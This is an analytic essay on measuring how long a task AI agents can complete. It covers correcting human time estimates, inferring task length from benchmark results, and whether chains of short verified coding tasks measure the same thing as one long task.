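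The sample has to be random because the tasks that are easiest to time aren't typical. METR's existing baselines aren't a random sample, since its baseliners could choose which tasks to attempt and often failed the hard ones. METR came closer to random sampling for MATH, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. Thomas Kwa worked through problems until he had four examples at each level, solved 24 of 28, and used his times for the whole benchmark. This took little effort, but it relied on one person's speed.

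To make the correction, the evaluator fits a straight line to the logarithms of the estimated and measured times. Suppose five timed tasks give these results:

| Estimated time | Measured time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 hours | 8 hours |

The best-fitting line is

log₂ M = 0.9 + 0.7 · log₂ E

where E is the estimated time and M is the predicted measured time, both in hours. This is the same as M = 1.87 · E^0.7. An untimed task with an estimate of one hour gets a corrected length of about 1.9 hours, and one with an estimate of six hours gets 6.5. The line corrects a consistent bias, such as missing learning time. It also corrects for the selection of overestimates among the longest tasks, because it predicts the average measured time of all tasks that received a given estimate.

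METR's figure of 1.05 implies that real estimates scatter nearly five times as much as the invented data, so an equally precise line would need about 23 times as many timed tasks, or 115. If half of all attempts succeed and each takes 4.5 hours, as in METR's original study, the timing would cost about $149,000 at the Google wage. This is roughly the cost of timing one month-long task, and it would improve the estimated length of every task within the sample's range.

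Beyond that range, the correction quickly becomes too imprecise to be useful. For tasks estimated at two hours, the example gives an average length of 3.0 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.1. For tasks estimated at one working month (167 hours), it gives 67 hours, with an interval from 16 to 280. Even that wide interval is valid only if the relationship stays a straight line for tasks 20 times as long as the longest one timed.

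METR's SWE-bench check shows why that assumption is risky. A straight line on logarithmic scales through its two averages would convert a 167-hour estimate into a task length of 13 hours. If the gap instead comes from a fixed 29 minutes of learning time, the corrected length is about 167.5 hours. The two explanations fit the short tasks almost equally well, but their results for the month-long task differ by a factor of 13.

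The evaluator therefore has to spend some of the timing budget on the longest tasks, even if only for one attempt at each. One completed attempt at a month-long task would probably show whether 13 hours or 167 is closer to the truth. An unfinished attempt can help too. Survival analysis, a statistical method described in METR's January 2026 note, would treat a failed 40-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than 40 hours. This works only if the person was still making a serious effort when time ran out, and METR's baseliners often gave up for other reasons.

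## Can task length be inferred from how well models do?

Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models, so benchmark results showing which models completed a task might be enough to infer its length, even if nobody has timed or estimated it. The method needs no human work beyond timing a few other tasks. But its estimates for single tasks are often off by a factor of four or more, and it works worst on the very long tasks that are most expensive to time.

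### From a table of results to hours

Liu, Gala and colleagues developed the method at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and described it in *BRIDGE* (2026). They start with a table of tasks and models, marking each success 1 and each failure 0. A model that tried a task several times gets a 1 if it succeeded at least half the time. The tasks come from METR's original suite, SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). About half the cells have a result.

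The share of models that fail a task is a poor measure of its difficulty, because a task looks harder if only weak models have tried it. Liu and colleagues instead use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model completes a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the same function as in METR's curve, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 1.10 for GDPval, so a model one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 75% of the time and one a unit below succeeds 25% of the time. For METR's tasks the discrimination is 3.92, and the same two models would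 succeed 98% and 2% of the time.

A program finds the values of a, b and θ that best explain the table. The difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues use METR's human times to convert them into hours with a straight line:

log h = slope · b + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time, h, by about 2.26. If a task takes a person an hour, an untimed task one unit harder gets an estimated length of about 2 hours 16 minutes, and one two units harder gets about 5 hours.

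The line also converts a model's ability into a time horizon, which is the length of a task whose difficulty equals that ability. Liu and colleagues found that the best models' horizons doubled about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's original estimate of seven months, but it is only partly independent because the task times come from METR's tasks. They rank Claude Opus 4.5 first, with a horizon of about two hours, while METR had estimated 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, includes both estimates.

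### How wrong is a single length?

The straight line fits METR's tasks with an R² of 0.81, so difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. The size of the error for a single task also depends on how widely the times vary. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 16 hours, the standard deviation of the errors is about 1.4 in natural log units, or a factor of four. About a third of the estimates would be off by more than that, and one in twenty by more than a factor of 15.

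METR's expert estimates had a standard deviation of 1.05, so an inferred length is a little over half as informative as one expert estimate. It may be less informative for new tasks, because the error for inferred lengths comes from the same tasks that Liu and colleagues used to fit the line.

The R² is high partly because METR's suite includes many tasks that take seconds. If the error stayed the same, the R² would be only about 0.5 for tasks between one minute and 16 hours. For tasks between one and 16 hours, assigning every task four hours would be more accurate than inferring its length from the models' results.

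Liu and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified by checking how often its lengths fell into the bucket that the contractors had chosen. They compared it with a simpler method that uses only each task's pass rate, and with direct estimates by Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

| Contractors' bucket | Tasks | BRIDGE | Pass rate only | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% | 97% | 0% |
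| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% | 1% | 57% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% | 0% | 74% |
| More than 4 hours | 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All tasks | 500 | 41.6% | 38.6% | 36.0% |

BRIDGE has the highest overall accuracy, but putting every task in the second bucket would have scored 52%. Its median lengths rise from one bucket to the next, so it captures some of the order. The buckets assume an engineer who already knows the code, whereas METR's times come from outsiders, so lengths based on METR's times should be longer than the contractors' estimates. BRIDGE's lengths instead cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, too short for most of the tasks in the second bucket, so this difference doesn't explain its errors.

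One reason may be the flat region that Fithian found in METR's data, where a task of a given difficulty could take a human almost any time between 2 and 30 minutes. Contamination may also make SWE-bench Verified unusually easy for models, so its tasks look shorter than they are.

The Cybench results look better. Liu and colleagues found that 12 of BRIDGE's 13 lengths were within a factor of two of the time the first competitors took to solve the challenge. But the R² was only 0.45, which suggests that the 13 times were fairly similar. If the errors are roughly log-normal, using the same average time for every challenge would have put ten or eleven within a factor of two. The first competitors to solve a challenge are also probably faster than METR's typical contractor, so their times aren't an ideal check on lengths based on METR's times.

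*BRIDGE* claims in its lay summary that its durations are accurate for machine-learning tasks too, but MLE-bench has no human times to check them against. The estimates for MLE-bench are at least in a sensible order, with a longer time for winning a medal in a competition than for submitting a valid entry.

The comparison on GDPval is more worrying. BRIDGE most often estimates that GDPval tasks take 4 to 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI's experts estimated an average of seven hours. A few tasks of several weeks raise that average, but they probably don't explain such a large gap. Gemini 3 Pro graded the models' work without seeing an expert's solution, and work with minor mistakes could pass. Lenient grading makes tasks look easier, which shortens BRIDGE's estimates.

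The link between GDPval and METR's hours is also weak. No model had results on both GDPval and METR's tasks, so the conversion has to go through other benchmarks. Only six models had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Liu and colleagues showed that randomly removing up to 70% of the results hardly changes the difficulties. This suggests that scattered gaps matter little, but it doesn't test the effect of having no results from recent models on METR's tasks.

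### Asking a model for the hours

A language model can also estimate a task's length directly from its description. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which chose the right SWE-bench time bucket for only 6.6% of tasks. On Cybench, both models ranked the challenges in roughly the right order but overestimated the times.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct estimates. For SWE-bench, the models were instructed to lean towards higher numbers when unsure and to allow time for writing tests. BRIDGE also used METR's timed tasks to convert its difficulties into hours, while the direct estimates were not adjusted against timed tasks. A few timed tasks could correct the models' estimates if they are consistently too high, as they can for human experts.

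To test direct estimates of task length, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tickets from open-source projects whose developers had tracked their time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Anthropic calls Claude's estimates only slightly worse, which is fair for ranking tasks. But on a logarithmic scale, the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers, so Claude's estimates accounted for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45%. Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, which would make progress look slower than it is if its estimates were used to calculate time horizons.

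Models may estimate task length better when they can see the finished work. METR (2026) had GPT-5 read summaries of coding sessions, including the code changes, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, and they were usually longer. But nobody had timed the work without AI, so the test only measures agreement with human estimates, which may also be wrong.

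Anthropic has used such estimates to calculate a time horizon. According to The Decoder, Claude analysed records of its own use and estimated how long each task would take a person and whether Claude had succeeded. For requests through Anthropic's API, the success rate fell from roughly 60% on tasks under an hour to 45% on tasks over five hours, reaching 50% at about 3.5 hours.

Because the decline is so gradual, small errors in judging success change the horizon a lot. If the tasks in the two groups typically take half an hour and eight hours, β is about 0.22. At that value, if Claude's success rate is really 5 percentage points lower than Claude judged, the horizon falls from 3.5 hours to about 1.4. The tasks also aren't a random sample because, as METR points out, people mostly give AI work they expect it to do well.

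### Quick for people, hard for models

Models can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes a person. Suppose a task takes a person 10 minutes but is three units harder for models than METR's 10-minute tasks. BRIDGE would multiply its length by 2.26³, or about 11.5, and estimate it at nearly two hours. A later model that learns the missing skill would then appear to have completed a two-hour task, though the work takes a person only 10 minutes.

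Such jobs are common in computer use, where an agent has to read a screen and operate ordinary programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compares how hard its tasks are for people, based on estimated completion times, with how hard they are for agents. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people, because agents had difficulty seeing and interacting with the screen. Human time still helps predict failure in computer use, but a conversion based on METR's software tasks would overestimate how long many of the easy jobs take people.

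The reasoning becomes circular when an evaluator uses inferred lengths to show that models struggle with longer tasks. Liu and colleagues plot the probability of success against inferred human time for four benchmarks, and success generally falls as time increases. But both numbers are calculated from the same difficulty b, and a higher b lowers the probability of success and raises the inferred time. The plot would therefore slope downwards even if human time had no effect on the models. Inferred lengths would have hidden the result on the Remote Labor Index, where success stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours that freelancers reported.

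Liu and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that difficulty correlates with human time on METR's tasks, and that the resulting trend is close to METR's. This is good evidence for software tasks like METR's, but weak evidence for other kinds of work. They suggest adding other task features to their model, such as the information or tools a task requires. That could distinguish tasks that need an unusual skill from tasks that are simply long. But the evaluator would need timed examples of each kind of work to calibrate the conversion from difficulty to human time, which would reduce the savings.

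### Tasks that no model completes

Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that every model failed, because estimates of their difficulty would be unreliable. Under the formula, if the best model has an ability of 2 and a task has a discrimination of 1, the model has a 1.8% chance of success at a difficulty of 6 and a 0.25% chance at a difficulty of 8. A few failed attempts wouldn't show which difficulty is right, yet the two imply human times that differ by a factor of five.

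An evaluator can therefore infer a month-long task's length only after some model has completed it. Leaving out unsolved tasks also skews a benchmark toward easier and probably shorter tasks. Evaluators may most need the lengths of the unsolved tasks, which would show how much further agents have to go.

Even if a model completed a month-long task, inferring the task's length from its difficulty would mean extrapolating far beyond the available evidence. If each unit of difficulty multiplies task length by 2.26, going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes almost three more units. Fithian thinks difficulty could level off again for longer tasks, in which case a day-long task and a month-long one could be equally difficult for a model.

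### Does a time horizon add anything to accuracy?

Some critics argue that a model's time horizon adds little information beyond the share of tasks it completes. Mathematically, they are partly right. If β is the same for every model and all tasks count equally, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number, so it depends only on how many of the tasks the model completes. For example, with ten tasks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, a model that completes only the five shortest gets a horizon of about 23 minutes, and so does a model that completes only the five longest.

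METR's original method fits a separate β for each model, so it would distinguish these two cases. But Fithian found that a shared β predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. In a further comparison, general ability scores for each model, once rescaled, matched METR's time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). They matched METR's horizons more closely than did horizons that allowed for the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's published horizons may therefore be closer to a general measure of ability than to a literal measure of task length.

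METR's curve, however, predicts how a model would do on a different mix of tasks, which accuracy alone can't do. To test this, an evaluator could estimate a model's horizon from short tasks, use the curve to predict its success rate on long ones, and compare the prediction with the model's actual results. If the predictions were accurate for several models, human time would add information that an accuracy score lacks. The long tasks need human times that don't depend on model results, because lengths inferred from those results would make the test circular.

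A similar test would show whether inferred lengths can replace timing. An evaluator could choose ten tasks that BRIDGE estimates at four hours, from different kinds of work, and pay people to do them. Two four-hour attempts per task would cost about $11,500 in total at the Google wage. If the measured times differed consistently between kinds of work, a single conversion from difficulty to hours would be wrong for at least some of them.

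## Does a chain of verified short tasks measure the same thing as one long task?

An evaluator who can't afford to time people on month-long tasks may already have hundreds of short tasks with tests and human times. The evaluator can join forty one-hour tasks into a chain without writing or timing any new ones, but completing that chain isn't the same as completing one 40-hour task. If the tasks are unrelated, the evaluator can largely predict the result by testing them separately. If each task builds on the agent's earlier code, the chain also tests whether the agent can handle the effects of its own mistakes. It still doesn't test whether the agent can plan the project, because other people have already done that.

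### How evaluators build chains

In an independent chain, no link uses another link's result. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Marathoner*, built 3,000 such chains to train an AI model. They picked the five tasks in each chain at random from 15,000 coding tasks from public repositories. The agent gets all five repositories and the five original sets of instructions joined into one. Each link keeps its own tests.

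A dependent chain needs tasks that affect one another, and a project's history is an easy place to find them. For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) pooled bug fixes from six SWE-bench-style benchmarks, sorted each project's fixes by date, and looked for neighbouring fixes that changed some of the same files, functions or classes. A program then applied the original fixes in order and confirmed that the tests passed at every step. This produced 100 chains with 304 bugs from 54 Python projects. The agent gets one bug report at a time and starts each fix from the code it left after the previous fix.

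Software did nearly all of this work, but the chains are short because existing benchmarks seldom include several consecutive fixes from one project. Ninety-seven of the chains have three tasks, and the longest has five.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, made longer chains with larger links. They used AI agents, with some human guidance, to group the commits between two releases of a project into "milestones", each with one development goal. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects, and each changes 27 files on average. A milestone may depend on several earlier ones, so the links form a network rather than a single line. The agent receives each milestone once it has submitted that milestone's prerequisites. *SWE-Chain* (2026) has 12 chains of successive package upgrades, in which each link is a whole release.

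Evaluators can also lengthen a task artificially. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways for its benchmark, HORIZON. Breadth extension combines separate tasks, such as stacking cubes and then lining up spheres. Depth extension inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task.

### Three ways to score a chain

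Under the strictest score, an agent succeeds only if it completes every link in the chain. Other scores count the links completed before the first failure, or all completed links. Suppose one agent fails only the second link of a ten-link chain, while another passes the first seven and fails the last three. Both fail under the strictest score. The second agent scores higher on links before the first failure (seven to one), but the first scores higher on total links completed (nine to seven).

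Passing an agent only if it completes every link gives the pass-or-fail result that METR's curve needs. Counting the links completed before the first failure gets more information from each run. If an agent first fails on the eighteenth one-hour link, it has succeeded at every length up to 17 hours and failed at 18. But these results all come from one run, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 separate runs.

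SWE-Milestone gives partial credit within each link. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent's code passes, and precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has 17 tests for the new work and 6,218 for existing features. If an agent passes 14 of the 17 and breaks nothing, it scores 90%. If it also breaks 60 existing tests, less than 1% of the total, its precision falls to 20% and its score to 32%. This is a reasonable way to penalise damage, but a score of 32% doesn't mean the agent completes 32% of milestones, so an evaluator can't use such scores as success rates when calculating a time horizon.

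### How long is a chain?

The obvious way to assign a length is to add up the human times for the links. For forty one-hour links, that gives 40 hours. The time one person would need for the whole chain is better described by

T = Σtᵢ − L + C

where the tᵢ are the times for the separate links, L is the learning time that the links share, and C is the extra time for switching between links, fitting the results together and getting tired.

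When the tasks in a chain all come from one project, learning that project can take up a large part of their total time. On the four issues from METR's own repository, the baseliners took 356 minutes in total and the maintainers 35. If most of the difference was learning time, at about 80 minutes per issue, one outsider who fixed all four in a row would need to learn the repository only once and would finish in about 115 minutes, around a third of the baseliners' total.

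Deng and colleagues found a smaller saving for agents. Partway through a project, agents needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than when they started the same milestone afresh, because they already knew the code. Later the number of turns rose as the agents spent more time on accumulated errors. These figures count agents' turns, so they don't show how much time a person would save.

HORIZON's formula for breadth extension adds up the minimum number of actions for each task, then adds a "coordination overhead" for extra work such as checking that stacking one object hasn't knocked over another. It subtracts nothing for learning shared between tasks, because it describes an ideal agent that never takes an unnecessary step.

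The two corrections can partly cancel. Suppose each of forty one-hour links includes 20 minutes of learning the same codebase. A person who does the whole chain learns the codebase only once, so the links take 27 hours. If each of the 39 joins between links adds 10 minutes, the total is 33.5 hours. An evaluator who added up the links' separate times would get 40 hours, which overstates the chain's length by about a fifth. This would also overstate the time horizon of any agent that completes half of such chains.

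METR's use of geometric means can also make the estimated time for a chain too low, because geometric means are lower than ordinary averages. If a person's speed varies from link to link, the total for many links will be close to the sum of the ordinary averages. With the spread METR found between single baselines, that sum is about 36% higher than the sum of the geometric means. If the variation instead comes from some people being slower on every link, the sum of the geometric means is correct. The true total is probably between the two sums.

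Timing a few people on whole chains would show how large these errors are, because each completed attempt could be compared with the sum of the times already recorded for the separate links. One attempt at a 40-hour chain would cost about $5,700 at the Google wage.

### What the links predict

If the links don't affect one another, the chance of completing an independent chain is the product of the chances of completing its links:

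P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

An agent that succeeds on 95% of one-hour links completes 40 in a row with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If it attempts all 40 links, it completes 38 on average. It gets through an average of between 16 and 17 before its first failure. To have an even chance of completing the whole chain, it needs a success rate of 98.3% per link. For the same chance over a working month of 167 one-hour links, it needs 99.6%.

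If this rule held exactly, an evaluator would learn nothing from running the chain that they hadn't already learned from testing each task separately. The chain could even be a worse test, because it would yield only one success or failure for 40 hours' worth of tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a continuous version of the same rule, the constant-hazard model. It assumes that for every further minute of human working time a task contains, an agent has the same chance of failing. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

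P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50% time horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h · log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours, the 80% horizon should be about 6.4 hours.

METR found a larger gap, four- to sixfold, which would put this agent's 80% horizon between 3.3 and 5 hours. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a single constant hazard rate predicts.

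Differences between tasks could explain this even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is one hour on half of the tasks and nine hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 2.5 hours and its 80% horizon about 38 minutes, a fourfold gap. The tasks with the higher hazard cause most of the early failures, while the others keep the success rate up at long lengths. METR's result therefore rules out using one hazard for every task, but not the product rule for a particular chain.

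For the same reason, METR's curve and the product rule can give different forecasts for the same number of hours. With a 20-hour horizon and β = 1, METR's curve predicts 95.2% success on a one-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task. The product rule predicts 14% on a chain of forty one-hour tasks. Measured on such chains, this agent's horizon would be about 14 hours instead of 20, and with β = 0.8 it would be about 8 hours.

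The length of the links can also affect the measured horizon. With β = 0.8, ten-minute links would reduce the same agent's horizon further, to about 5.4 hours. An evaluator who reports a time horizon from independent chains should therefore give the link length along with the total.

### Small errors grow with the chain

Under the product rule, a small error in the success rate per link produces a large error in the predicted success rate for the chain. An agent with a true success rate of 94% per link completes forty links 8% of the time, while one at 96% does so 20% of the time. The problem is worse over a working month of 167 links, where a rate of 99.0% gives a 19% chance of completing them all and 99.6% gives about an even chance. An evaluator would need roughly 1,100 runs of single links to tell those two rates apart reliably.

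Faulty tests are a greater danger. If one link in twenty has a test that no correct solution can pass, 87% of forty-link chains are impossible to complete. Faults as common as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro would make nearly every long chain impossible. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of coding tests in which an AI reviewer disagreed with 1.4% of the results from tests written by hand for a benchmark, and with 32.4% of those from tests inherited from pull requests. Even at the lower rate, if every disagreement were over a correct solution wrongly rejected, a perfect agent would complete a forty-link chain only 57% of the time.

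Using an agent's average success rate per link can also mislead. Suppose an agent completes each link 99% of the time in half of a set of 40-link chains, and 91% of the time in the other half. Multiplying the 95% average over 40 links gives 13%, but the agent would complete about 35% of the chains because it does so well on the easier half. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the success rates within each chain before averaging across chains.

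### Comparing the chain with the prediction

An agent may do worse on a chain than the links predict. It may lose track of an instruction, fill its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) with old output, or damage code that it needs later. To separate such effects from the ordinary accumulation of failures, Peng and colleagues propose a measure called the horizon residual:

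Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

P_expected is the success rate on the whole chain predicted from the agent's results on the separate links, and P_observed is its actual success rate on the whole chain. Each separate link has to start from a stated point with the earlier links correctly completed, and the agent must have the same model, tools and instructions in both tests. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a positive residual means the agent did worse on the chain than predicted.

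In a hypothetical example from Peng and colleagues, an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, so its predicted rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ = ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. Peng and colleagues ran no experiment of their own.

The approximate variance of the residual is

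Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed)

where qᵢ is the success rate on link i, mᵢ is the number of times the agent tried that link, and m₀ is the number of times it tried the whole chain. With 100 attempts at each repair and 100 at the full set, the variance in the example is about 0.10. The shortfall could then plausibly be anything from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 7.6. Nine-tenths of that variance comes from the runs of the whole chain, because so few of them succeed. Long chains with low success rates therefore need many runs, which makes them costly even though nobody has to time a person.

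A residual shows that something went wrong between the links but not what. Peng and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Sinha and others that tested one possible cause. It varied how many of the earlier answers were wrong while keeping the number and format of earlier turns the same. Models were more accurate when fewer earlier answers were wrong, so the product rule can fail because earlier errors make later ones more likely. But the task was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary work.

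HORIZON shows how hard long runs are to interpret without a prediction to compare them with. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. As they extended the tasks, success at first stayed fairly level or fell slowly, then dropped sharply. For equally difficult links, the product rule instead predicts that the first added link causes the largest drop. At 80% per link, success falls from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%.

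The sharp drop could mean that the length of a task itself hurts an agent's performance. But the added steps may have been harder than the original ones, and Peng and colleagues point out that HORIZON has no matched test of the separate stages. The point at which success drops sharply is also out of date, because the main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are from 2025.

### Fixing bugs in code the agent has already changed

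ChainSWE comes closer to a proper comparison. Jin and colleagues tested seven models, each with three ways of managing its context. In one test, the agent started every bug from code in which the original developers had correctly fixed all the earlier ones. In another, it inherited its own code but began a new conversation for each bug. In a third, it kept both its code and the conversation. Averaged over the seven models, the success rates on the three-bug chains were:

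| What the agent starts with | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier code | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Its own earlier code | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Its own earlier code and conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% |

Agents did better on the later bugs when the earlier code was correct, so those bugs are not harder in themselves. Across all 304 bugs, average success fell from 58.9% with correct earlier code to 36.5% with the agent's own earlier code. Keeping the conversation history made almost no difference on average, so a crowded context wasn't the main problem in chains this short.

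Success on whole chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% is the share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug when it started each one from correct code, and the horizon residual uses this share as its predicted success rate. The average residual is therefore only ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, so the product rule's prediction was close to the observed rate for chains of three bugs.

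The two results are consistent because most of the damage happened in chains that had already failed. Agents working on their own code fixed the third bug in 22% of chains and all the bugs in 17%, so they fixed the third bug after failing an earlier one in only about 5%. Because at least one of the first two bugs remained unfixed in 65% or more of the chains, agents fixed the third bug after such a failure roughly 8% of the time at most, compared with 65% when they started from correct code. A score that requires every bug to be fixed doesn't reflect this drop, because a chain with an earlier failure counts as failed whether or not the third bug is fixed.

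Some of these later failures come from the way the chains are scored. The developers wrote the third bug's tests for code in which the first two bugs were already fixed. In one chain, an agent edited only two of the five files that the developers had changed. A later test failed because of the missing edits, although the agent had correctly changed the file that the later bug was about. Agents also caused failures by changing too much, but among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, missing edits were the cause about nine times as often. Some of the missing edits may have been impossible to infer from the earlier bug reports.

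The prediction also depends on how an evaluator calculates it. Starting from correct code, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs. Multiplying these rates predicts that it would complete 33% of chains, but it fixed every bug in 24% of them. Jin and colleagues had kept only chains in which another model fixed more than half of the bugs, which probably left many chains with one hard bug and few in which every fix fails. When GPT-5.5 worked from its own code, it completed 23% of chains. The residual is 0.37 if the evaluator predicts 33% by multiplying the averages, and 0.04 if the evaluator uses the 24% counted within chains.

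A small residual on three links doesn't guarantee a small one on forty. If success on a three-link chain is 15% below the product rule's prediction, each of the two joins lowers it by about 8%. If every further join had the same effect, a forty-link chain would succeed about one twenty-fourth as often as the rule predicts. For an agent with a 95% success rate per link, the predicted 13% would fall to about 0.5%. ChainSWE doesn't show whether the reduction per join grows or shrinks in longer chains.

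### Longer projects

SWE-Milestone has 14 milestones per project on average, and agents did far worse when they had to build on their own work. Leading models scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the original developers' code. The best score when models built on their own earlier code was 38.03%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

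The share of milestones that agents completed in full was much lower, at 13.37% for the best model on that measure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The milestones completed in full were mostly early ones. In *SWE-Chain*, where agents also carry their own changes forward, nine combinations of agents and models averaged a resolving rate of 44.8%.

Deng and colleagues examined the causes of the losses and found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate throughout a project, but broke existing features faster than they repaired them. A single early mistake could make tests fail in dozens of later milestones. The effect of early mistakes on later work is one of the main difficulties of long tasks, and a set of separate short tasks can't test it.

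Part of the drop from over 80% to 38% comes from the scoring formula, which is very sensitive to a few broken tests and can count the same unrepaired fault against several milestones. Peng and colleagues add that the separate scores don't yet predict the result for a whole project, because nobody has combined them along the dependency paths between milestones. The experiment shows that inherited mistakes matter a great deal, but it doesn't provide a horizon residual.

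The benchmark doesn't provide a time horizon either. Deng and colleagues sort the milestones by estimated human effort rather than measured working time. Running the whole benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5 cost only about $500, so timing people would be most of the expense of turning it into a time-horizon test.

### What ready-made links leave out

Even a chain in which later tasks depend on earlier ones gives the agent a plan, because someone has already divided the project into pieces, put them in a workable order and decided what each piece has to achieve. On a real long task, deciding what to do first can be one of the hardest parts. Deng and colleagues deliberately separate this planning from the coding they want to test.

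These chains also follow a plan that is known to work, because the original developers used it to finish the project. An agent given a month to replace a company's accounting software might choose a way of storing payments in the first week that can't handle two currencies, and discover the problem only in the fourth. It would then have to recognise that the plan was wrong and decide how much work to throw away. A chain built from the finished project would probably ask for support for two currencies in an early link, so the agent would never face that decision.

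Fixed links can also penalise a good plan that differs from the original. An agent may solve the second link in a valid way that makes the fifth unnecessary, or that doesn't fit the tests for the fifth. Peng and colleagues warn that, for this reason, results from separate starting points may not combine into one possible project.

Finally, each link in the chain comes with a definition of "finished". For SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues matched the acceptance criteria to the tests, and reviewers checked that they were clear in every specification. Without such criteria, an agent has to decide for itself when a project is done, and it can stop too early or spend days improving something nobody needs.

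Chains of independent tasks leave out even more of what a long task measures. Five people could split up Zhang and colleagues' chained tasks, just as they could split up METR's thousand mathematics problems, although Zhang and colleagues describe the tasks as requiring coordination across several large repositories. The chains may test whether an agent keeps working after a long run, but they have almost no continuity between tasks.

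Practising on such chains may still help agents with other long work, though that would not by itself make the chains a valid test of it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding chained tasks to the training raised a small model's score from 22.7 to 24.9 on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 difficult programming problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the score rose from 51.3 to 54.8, a gain of about three tasks. The improvement may have come partly from the additional training data, because the chains were added to an existing set of 5,000 tasks.

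### Does real work arrive as checked tickets?

Many software teams already work through chains of short, verified tasks. A manager or senior engineer divides a project into tickets, a developer completes one, and automated tests and a colleague check it before the next begins. If agents will mostly receive work in this form, a benchmark doesn't need to test whether they can plan the project themselves.

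The defence is partly right. A dependent chain is a better test for such a team than a set of unrelated bug fixes, because it shows whether the agent leaves the code ready for the next ticket. It is also a better test than one large task if the team never intends to give the agent one.

But the tasks in the benchmarks are specified more clearly than most real tickets. Deng and colleagues found that the original issues and pull requests were often vague, out of date or disconnected from the final code. They had a language model write new specifications from the finished solution, which human reviewers then corrected. The new specifications average 1,348 words, compared with 195 for the original issues in SWE-bench. A developer who receives a vague ticket has to ask questions or investigate, and the rewritten specifications remove much of that work.

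Checks in real projects also differ from those in benchmarks. Maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests, so a link that counts as complete in a benchmark might not be complete in a real project. But a team that finds a fault normally sends the work back before moving on. In ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, the agent isn't told that its work failed and continues to the next link with the faulty code.

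Sending failed work back can make an agent much more likely to complete a chain. Suppose a check catches every failure by the agent that completes 95% of its links, and allows one more attempt. If the second attempt has the same 95% chance, the success rate per link rises to 99.75% and the chance of completing forty links rises from 13% to 90%. If the agent can correct only half of its failures, the chance of completing all forty is 36%. If it makes the same mistake every time, the chance stays at 13%. A chain without feedback may therefore greatly underestimate how useful an agent would be to a team that checks every ticket.

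Evaluators could easily add this feature by returning failed links with the reviewer's comments or the names of the failing tests, but they would then have to count the reviewers' time as part of the work. The result would apply to an agent whose work humans check regularly, and would be weak evidence about an agent that works alone for a month.

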